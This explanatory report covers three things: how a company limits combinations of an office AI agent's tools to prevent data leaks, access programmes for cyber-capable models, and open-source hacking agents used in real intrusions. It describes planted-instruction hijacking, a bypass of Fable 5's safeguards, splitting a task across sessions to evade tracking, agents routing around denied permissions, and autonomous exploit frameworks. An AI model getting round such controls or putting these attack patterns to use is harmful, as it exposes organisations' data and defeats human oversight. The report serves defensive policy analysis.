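The table below expands the office assistant example to show how a company could derive limits from a list of capabilities. Its four marks are adapted from IMDA's risk factors. IMDA counts access to external systems twice, because it can let hostile content in and let data or actions out, so the table has a column for each risk.

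| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in outside content | Acts outside the organisation | Hard to undo | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company files | Yes | No | No | No | Only folders the user can open |
| Look up customer record | Yes | No | No | No | One record at a time |
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only the user's own mailbox |
| Read calendar | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only the user's own calendar |
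| Open web page | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only approved sites |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes | Approval for outside addresses |
| Pay invoice | No | No | Yes | Yes | Approval, known suppliers, a spending cap |
| Post on social media | No | No | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Delete company file | No | No | No | Yes | Approval |
| Save draft | No | No | No | No | None |
| Calculate | No | No | No | No | None |
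| Book meeting room | No | No | No | No | None |

Some of the marks need explanation. A calendar counts as taking in outside content because strangers can send invitations containing text. Opening a web page counts as acting outside the organisation because the agent has to send the site an address, which can contain private data. The file search is marked "no" for outside content, which is correct only if nobody saves documents from suppliers or customers in the company's files.

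Removing a tool is the strongest limit, and it suits tools that the job doesn't need. An office assistant doesn't need to post on the company's social media accounts, for example, and removing that tool is more reliable than telling the model not to use it. IMDA likewise prefers access controls that block a tool call over instructions that forbid it.

Most of the other tools are worth keeping in a narrower form. For example, the assistant can look up one customer at a time but can't export the whole database. Approval is best reserved for actions that are both necessary and hard to undo, such as payments.

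No tool in the table both reads private data and acts outside the organisation. Someone reviewing the tools one at a time would therefore find none that could leak customer records by itself.

### Why single entries are not enough

The customer lookup and the email tool can leak a record together. Twelve tools make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and a careful person could review them all in a day. But an agent can also use tools in different orders and use the same tool more than once. The number of possible chains of up to three steps is

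12 + 12² + 12³ = 1,884.

At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 157 hours. Allowing a fourth step would add another 20,736 chains.

There is some evidence that combinations of tools cause many of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications by Wu, Yao and colleagues, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (83%) required more than one tool. The study's method was designed to find such flaws, so the true share is probably lower.

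A company can avoid reviewing every chain by writing rules for classes of tools. To prevent leaks, it needs only three classes: tools that read private data, tools that act outside the organisation and tools that do neither. The assistant has four tools in each class. The classes form 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 chains of one to three steps, and one rule blocks all the dangerous ones by barring the agent from acting outside the organisation after it has read private data.

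The exact wording of the rule makes a large difference. The table counts how many of the 1,884 chains each version would block.

| Rule | Chains blocked |
|---|---|
| No outside action immediately after reading private data | 400 |
| No outside action at any later point after reading private data | 464 |
| No task may include both | 800 |

The narrowest rule misses 64 chains in which the agent does something harmless between reading private data and sending it. For example, the agent could search the company's files, save what it finds as a draft and then email the draft. To catch these chains, the agent software has to keep a record for the rest of the task that the agent has read private data.

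The broadest rule, which forbids combining the two classes in one task, is the easiest to enforce because the company can apply it before the agent starts. But it also blocks 336 chains, such as opening a web page and then checking the calendar, in which every outside action comes before the agent reads anything private.

Even the middle version would stop the assistant from reading an email and replying to it, which is a large part of office work, so a company would need exceptions. It could let the assistant reply to the sender but require approval for any new address. It could keep an outright ban for combinations that few tasks need, such as looking up a customer and opening a web page.

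Other harms need their own rules. For example, if a planted instruction could make the agent delete files, the company also needs a rule about hard-to-undo actions taken after the agent reads outside content. The four marks together divide the 12 tools into six profiles, which make 258 chains of up to three steps. That is more than 39 but only about a seventh of the original number.

### A test of rules for combinations

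Schneider and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft AI, built a system that enforces such rules. Each tool has a policy that records how sensitive its data can be, whether that data may leave the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, which networks it can use and how long a session can last. The sensitivity levels, from lowest to highest, are public, internal, confidential and restricted.

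When an agent requests a set of tools, the system combines their policies by taking the strictest value of each. For sensitivity C and permitted networks Z, that means

C_eff = max(C₁, …, Cₙ) and Z_eff = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ.

If one tool handles confidential data, the whole session counts as confidential. The system refuses any set of tools that includes both one that handles confidential data and one that sends data out. Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so a reviewer who has approved a set needs to consider only what the new tool changes.

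The system has two modes. In the stricter "clearance" mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set. The "taint" mode drops that requirement but still stops sensitive data from leaving. Schneider and colleagues ran both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. They modelled 22 of the tools on those of a real coding agent.

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
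|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools, counting both orders | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These figures measure how much the rules block, not how well they work. Nobody labelled the combinations as harmful or harmless, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Schneider and colleagues point out that the rates depend on how the catalogue distributes its tools across the sensitivity levels.

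Many of the blocked combinations look harmless. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed only because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. One such pair combines reading a company wiki with reading confidential files, although neither tool can send anything out. The email policy conflicted with all 15 others in both modes. An office assistant using that catalogue could not have a wiki reader and an email tool in the same session until somebody rewrote the email policy.

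Schneider and colleagues check whole sets because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Each pair shares a network, but no network is common to all three. For the catalogue they tested, though, checking pairs would have given the same answers with much less work. In taint mode, any two of 12 policies were compatible, as were any two of the three public ones, so 220 + 1 = 221 sets of three pass every pairwise check. The system allowed exactly that number.

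The system also tracks what the agent reads while it runs. In one demonstration scenario, an agent read public documents and then queried employees' salaries, which the database tool was allowed to do. The system then treated the session as confidential, and when the agent tried to upload a file to an outside service, it blocked the upload and ended the session. The same upload would have been allowed before the salary query, so this block is similar to the rule that blocks 464 chains in the office example. The demonstration covered only three scenarios, all chosen by the researchers, so it confirms that the mechanism runs as designed but doesn't measure how often it stops leaks or raises false alarms.

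### A thirteenth tool that runs code

Now suppose the company gives its office assistant a thirteenth tool, which runs any code the agent writes. The list grows to 78 pairs and 2,379 chains. These counts understate what the agent can do because they assume that each call does one thing, while a single script can search the company's files, compress what it finds and send the result to an outside address. Unless the company restricts the tool, it has a "yes" in every column, and each of the 495 new chains could break the rule against leaks through that tool alone. Such general tools accounted for nearly half of the downloads in Stein's census.

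Requiring approval offers little protection when an agent asks to run a script. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The company therefore has to restrict the computer on which the code runs. ARC requires an agent's code to run only in an isolated environment, with network access blocked by default. If that environment also contains no company files except those a person puts there, the code tool can do little more than the calculator. It then belongs to the class of tools that neither read private data nor act outside, and the number of class chains stays at 39. However, the code can't download a software package or query a company database, which are common reasons for wanting such a tool. ARC also requires a list of forbidden commands, but this is a weaker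 defence because a script can often get the same result with a command not on the list.

Schneider and colleagues' catalogue includes a command line that can run any program. The policy describes this tool as handling restricted data and sending nothing out, which is true only if the command line has no network connection. The check on combinations uses the description and doesn't examine the commands, so a wrongly described tool could leak a file without triggering the check.

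### Upkeep and false alarms

Someone has to keep the descriptions up to date, because tools change with each new version. Schneider and colleagues suggest that tool developers write the policies, because they know their tools best, while a central security team sets minimum standards and checks the results. They want this check because developers have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets their tool run smoothly.

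A risk list can easily become inconsistent with the assessments based on it, as ARC's has. The app-building agent has 48 applicable risks and the research assistant's include numbers 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46. The revision also cut the number of capability risks to 28, from 45 in GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, part of the 2025 website. It dropped "sending malicious content to recipients", one of the entries closest to deliberate misuse. A company that built its forms on the first version would have to redo much of the work.

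Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because a company can correct a rule that stopped honest work but can't take back a leaked file. This is right about any single decision, but people who are blocked too often eventually look for ways around the rules, which then protect nothing. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a similar problem with agents, which by design try another route when a user denies them permission. If a company removes the social media tool but leaves the web tool unrestricted, the agent may post through the website.

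### Approval fatigue

Many of the limits in the office example depend on a person reviewing requests and refusing some of them. A randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), tested how well people do this. When participants reviewed an agent's actions step by step, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Their review stopped most of the overreach, but that error rate is too high for large payments.

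In an analysis of the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote for themselves in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did. Only 16 of those people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10 to 40 points. A security team working from a register like ARC's might write better rules than an individual user.

People will probably find it harder to stay attentive in real work than in an experiment. If the office assistant sends 30 emails a day to outside addresses and one in a thousand contains something it shouldn't, the person approving them will see a bad one about every seven weeks. These numbers are invented, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that the user had turned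 on automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports about agents and files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding from Anthropic, that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

Fewer approval requests would help. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking, needs permission once per session to edit them, and asks again if a previously approved type of command looks suspicious. IMDA also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast responses may mean nobody is really checking.

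The content of a request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A request to email a supplier looks harmless if it omits the fact that the agent took the text from a customer's record three steps earlier. A system that already tracks what the agent has read could include that fact.

### When the operator is the misuser

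ARC's three types of failure are an agent's error, an outsider's manipulation and a faulty tool. None covers a criminal whose agent does what its owner wants. In the 2025 espionage campaign, GTG-1002 chose its agent's tools, set the approval points and gave the approvals itself, so a capability list would only have helped the group organise its work.

The method can still restrain people who don't control the rules. If an employee asks the office assistant to email customer records to a private address, the same rule would apply as for a hijacked agent. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. But the employee would approve their own email, so an approval request triggered by private data should go to someone else.

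The employee could also get around a rule that covers only one session by splitting the task. The assistant could save the records as a draft on Monday and email the draft on Tuesday, when the new session has no record of where the text came from. DecompBench's divided tasks relied on the same weakness. To prevent this, the system would have to label the draft as private and keep the label on every copy.

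A company that offers an agent to the public can impose rules on its customers in the same way. An authorisation record like the World Economic Forum's may also help the company show regulators that it knows what its agents do. However, the company can enforce its rules only on tools that run through its own software, and GTG-1002 ran its tools itself.

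## Limiting cyber-capable models to checked users

GTG-1002 controlled its own tools but not the model it used. A model's developer can decide who may use the model and for what. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving only vetted users access to their strongest or least restricted models for cybersecurity work. They gave everyone else versions that block much of that work.

### How the terms changed during 2026

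OpenAI began the programme in February with a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the programme as a framework based on identity and trust.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

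A week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for vetted users that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a single model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Around 100 US organisations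 regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

On 6 October, Anthropic began letting security teams outside Glasswing apply for access to its Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program. The program had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic expanded it to three tiers that cover all three model families.

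### From a test score to a limit

In principle, a developer tests a model's capabilities and adds safeguards or restricts access if the results cross a threshold. OpenAI follows this sequence fairly closely. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, has a "High" level for cyber capability. GPT-5.4 reached that level, so OpenAI released it with extra protections and limited the more permissive variant to vetted users, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

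Anthropic's decisions depend more on judgement. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers its systemic-risk duties under EU law, sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model in Tier 1 and reports no novel offensive capability. The company still blocked public access to much of the model's cyber work because the test results were strong and getting closer to Tier 2.

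Rathod (2026) makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld although its scaling policy did not require it. Acting early was sensible, because waiting for Tier 2 would have meant giving everyone a model that could already do most of an attacker's technical work. But when Anthropic acts outside its policy, outsiders cannot use the published tiers to predict which model it will restrict next, or to check whether it applies the same standard consistently.

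### What the tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

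The network attack is the more relevant test for misuse by agents because each step depends on earlier ones. Mythos Preview acted as an agent, with network access and instructions to attack. But the network had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The results also depended on the token limit, since performance was still improving when the agent reached 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

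Anthropic's own tests separate finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). The table compares three models with their safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working attacks built from known crashes | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs the model took control of, out of about 830 starting points | 17 | 13 | 4 |
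| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that found at least a crash | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

These were also tests of agents. In the Firefox test, the model could try out its attacks in an isolated environment. That environment left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to get through, so the 98% figure overstates the chance of breaking into someone's computer.

The three models found flaws about equally often and differed mainly in how well they could exploit them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also found that Mythos Preview made a big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code. Older benchmarks had partly hidden the jump because the leading models were already close to the maximum score. The difference in exploitation is more useful for deciding about access than the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's announcement, because it shows what the restricted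 model adds to the public ones.

A restriction tied to one model can quickly become outdated. On CyScenarioBench, another cyber test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Restricting only the Mythos family would have left a stronger tool for attackers unrestricted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own tasks, so that score is weak evidence of which company's model is more dangerous.

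### Why the request is not enough

Looking for software flaws is dual-use. Even building an attack has a defensive purpose, because a maintainer with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which ones an intruder could exploit.

The rules that applied in July, set out in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divided cyber requests into two groups. Writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk has little or no defensive use, so Anthropic blocked it even for approved users. Exploiting flaws and building offensive tools counted as "high risk dual use", which Anthropic blocked by default but allowed for people who could show a legitimate need.

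Anthropic also uses the kind of software involved as a clue to the user's purpose. Any user can have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but the model will not search compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled product. This clue can be wrong, because attackers can download the source code of any open-source project, and a hospital checking a medical device may have only the compiled program. Anthropic blocks searches of compiled programs even though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them.

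Because the two companies can learn little from the request itself, they also consider who is asking, in what setting, and whether anyone can monitor what happens next. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI says it may limit its permissive models where it can see less about the user or their purpose, such as on third-party platforms or in accounts that keep no data.

### What everyone else gets

Fable 5.1 screens cyber requests in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. The detectors fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company estimates that Fable 5.1 is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. This estimate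 applies only to users who don't get around the detectors. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

In an example from OpenAI, an unverified user asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on a known flaw. Either the system flags the conversation and points the user to the verification programme, or the model declines and offers a defensive alternative, such as a script that checks whether a computer runs the vulnerable version.

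Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to lower the chance of missing a harmful one. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards across all subjects triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes people who never ask about security. One company founder told Axios that customers were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. After changes in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

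A developer can also share what a restricted model produces without letting people instruct it. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos scans their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. This is the same approach as narrowing a tool in the office assistant example, applied to a whole model. A list of flaws could still help someone who had stolen the code, but they would have to write the attack with another model or by hand.

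### Who qualifies

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
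| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its profession, such as a recognised accreditation. A small firm without accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access.

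Other conditions protect against someone stealing an approved account. Members must use multi-factor login, and the two higher tiers require background checks on staff. Anthropic keeps conversations by default to look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic to knock it offline.

Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent vulnerability research that follows the programme's rules. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, and those clients may not prompt the model themselves.

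### Distance to harm

A high score on a hacking test shows that a model has a skill, but the risk it adds depends on who uses it and what they could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's ladder consists of the skills, money, equipment and access they already have, and AI can add rungs. A test should therefore name the harm and the actor, identify the obstacle that the model removes, and list the obstacles that remain.

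CSIS likens this to the marginal-risk approach in NIST's updated guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A cyberattack requires nothing like the materials and laboratory work of a biological attack, so an agent can provide more of what an attacker needs, and its test scores come closer to measuring the real danger than they do in biology.

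The Amazon researchers, for example, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The safeguards' failure alarmed the government. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was trying to have the export controls lifted, but other researchers can repeat the test on the public models.

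The same model can help some attackers much more than others. GTG-1002 already knew how to hack and mainly gained labour from Claude. A model that writes reliable attack code could help a criminal gang that has to buy such code more than an intelligence service with its own specialists.

One weakness of using marginal risk to decide whether to release a model is that the baseline keeps rising. If each developer compares its new model with the best one already available, every release can seem to add little risk, even when the releases together add a lot within a year. Also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would show the total increase.

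### Defenders left outside

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large companies, although small software projects and local hospitals also have flaws to fix and far fewer people to fix them. Anthropic has since widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June, announced $35 million in credits in August to help secure open-source software, and now lets individuals apply for Defense Access. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under the earlier version of the programme. This is one person's experience, and in the autumn Anthropic warned Red Team applicants of delays.

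Some honest users still can't get access. Freelance penetration testers, however experienced, can't get Red Team Access as individuals. Defenders outside the US have also had less certain access than American ones. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations when it released the model in September, according to tbreak, although flaws in widely used software affect every country that runs it.

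### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When it assesses an organisation, it also considers the risk that a government could compel access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them means that a private company is deciding which countries and institutions get better defences.

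Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while rivals must apply to Anthropic for permission to build their own scanners on the model. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. The safety argument for this distinction is sound, but the distinction also favours the kind of product Anthropic already sells. When it launched Glasswing, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who for now can only reapply.

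### Identity and intent

Checking a user's passport doesn't reveal what they plan to do. GTG-1002 got help by telling Claude that it worked for security firms. The verification programme would have required evidence of this, which would stop many criminals. A state-backed group could probably still qualify by setting up a real company, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year. An approved employee could also misuse their access. In-house teams have to confirm in their application that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this general promise doesn't show whether a particular target has agreed.

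The model is not a strong second check on users who have been admitted. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. An attacker who gets into the programme may therefore have more success with a false story than they would with a public model.

Verification is more useful for detecting misuse than for predicting it. Spreading an attack over many accounts, as GTG-1002 did, is harder when each account requires a registered business or a different person's passport. A banned member also can't return just by using a new email address.

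### Whether the delay helped

Access rules don't restrict anyone who can download a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). With that gap, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusual jump and the average gap may not apply to it. Anthropic similarly predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. An attacker with such a model could run it inside an openly published attack framework.

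The argument for restriction is therefore that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the new model before attackers have anything as good. Defenders get another head start each time the leading models improve. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 2.6 (2^(6.5/4.7)) over a lag of six and a half months, so vetted defenders would keep a real advantage even after the open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

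There is good evidence that defenders used the time to find flaws. By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some repairs are well documented. The maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, have fixed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Other maintainers have fixed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg and a set of Linux flaws that Mythos Preview had linked together to take full control of a machine.

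The evidence on repairs overall is weaker. CyberScoop reported in June that Claude Security had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that pace, 10,000 repairs would take about 14 weeks, well within a six-month head start. But Claude Security was then running on Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, so those repairs don't show a benefit from restricting Mythos. They were also mostly made by companies fixing code they controlled, whereas volunteer maintainers have to fix many of the flaws in shared software. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

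A patch also protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Measuring what the delay achieved would require Anthropic and its partners to report how many of the flaws had patches, and how many affected machines had installed them, by the time an open-weight model could exploit the flaws.

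## Hacking agents published for authorised security testing

A company that restricts a model has no control over the agent software that other people build. Several groups have published hacking agents for testing defences, and anyone can download them. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and Cairn among the frameworks that attackers now use. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

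### What the frameworks are for

CyberStrikeAI covers most of a penetration tester's job. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the project's description said that it "connects planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace". Professional testers have good reason to want all of these features, because clients expect proof of what the tester did and found. The project's GitHub page also carried the warning "Use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test", but it was up to users to decide whether they had that authorisation.

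PentAGI's developers describe it as a fully autonomous system for penetration testing, meant for security professionals, researchers and enthusiasts. They released its core under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose.

Cairn is harder to classify. Many people call it a penetration-testing tool, but *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study by the security company NorForge, describes it as a general engine for solving problems step by step. A user gives it a starting point and a goal. Its agents post each fact they discover to a shared board, choose a next step and repeat until they reach the goal. A person can add hints along the way. None of this is specific to hacking, so a description of how Cairn works reveals little about how people use it, as with the browser tools in Stein's census.

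### The attacks on Japanese organisations

*CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes what TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found on three servers that attackers had left exposed to the internet. On one server, an attacker had used CyberStrikeAI over a short period in October 2026. The framework divided the work among 44 agents, which between them looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, kept control of compromised machines, extracted data and wrote reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

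TrendAI identified at least 19 targets, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each target had a report in the same format and an index of evidence. CyberStrikeAI's record-keeping, which makes it useful to an honest tester's client, also kept the attacker's work organised.

The agents probed 19 organisations for weaknesses but did not necessarily break into all of them. TrendAI could not tell which AI models the attacker had used, so it is unclear whether a model provider could have noticed the activity.

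The other two servers belonged to attackers who relied less on AI. In one case, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and build tools faster. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. TrendAI found that agents had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". CISA likewise says that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' tactics or the flaws they target. Swiss, Italian and German agencies issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

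Before the Japanese case, attackers had already used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against FortiGate security appliances, which The Hacker News covered in March. In November, the security company Kaspersky described its use against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers went from initial reconnaissance to control of the victim's whole Windows domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers.

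### PentAGI and Cairn

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers attacks with the other two frameworks. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google saw open-source frameworks including PentAGI and Cairn used against a US aerospace organisation and others across Asia. That wording does not show which framework the attackers used against which target. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, links Cairn to the aerospace intrusions, so the public evidence on PentAGI is thinner.

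The evidence of what attackers achieved with Cairn is better. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a campaign by Chinese-speaking attackers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that they gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations. This success rate is much higher than GTG-1002's in 2025, but it doesn't show that Cairn is better than GTG-1002's framework, because the two groups chose different targets and success can mean anything from one stolen file to full control.

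Amazon reported that Chinese hackers used Cairn while breaching several Asian universities, and apparently discovered a software flaw that the vendor did not know about. If so, Cairn sometimes helps hackers find new flaws as well as try known ones faster.

### exploit_agent

The same Google report describes a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. Nobody has offered a defensive purpose for it. It links several agents, some running on leading hosted models and others on models that the attackers ran themselves. The agents watch for security patches to widely used software, infer what flaw each patch repairs, write an attack on that flaw and carry it out.

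Google attributes the system to Russian speakers because its code contains Russian comments, but has not named a group or a state. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had not observed a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

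People still built exploit_agent, and a configuration file had instructions for where its user should enter the keys for "auto-exploitation", so "no human" describes only the intrusions. "First" also depends on the definition. Miessler's dataset includes other reports of AI acting entirely on its own, although Google's claim covers working out the flaw as well as attacking it. By contrast, GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in.

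Much of what exploit_agent does is dual-use. Defenders also study patches, for example to decide which ones to install first. But exploit_agent goes straight from writing an attack to using it on someone else's website, with no step where anyone checks for permission. Investigators also found related scripts, including one that removed the footholds rival attackers had left on hacked servers, which was probably not meant to help the servers' owners.

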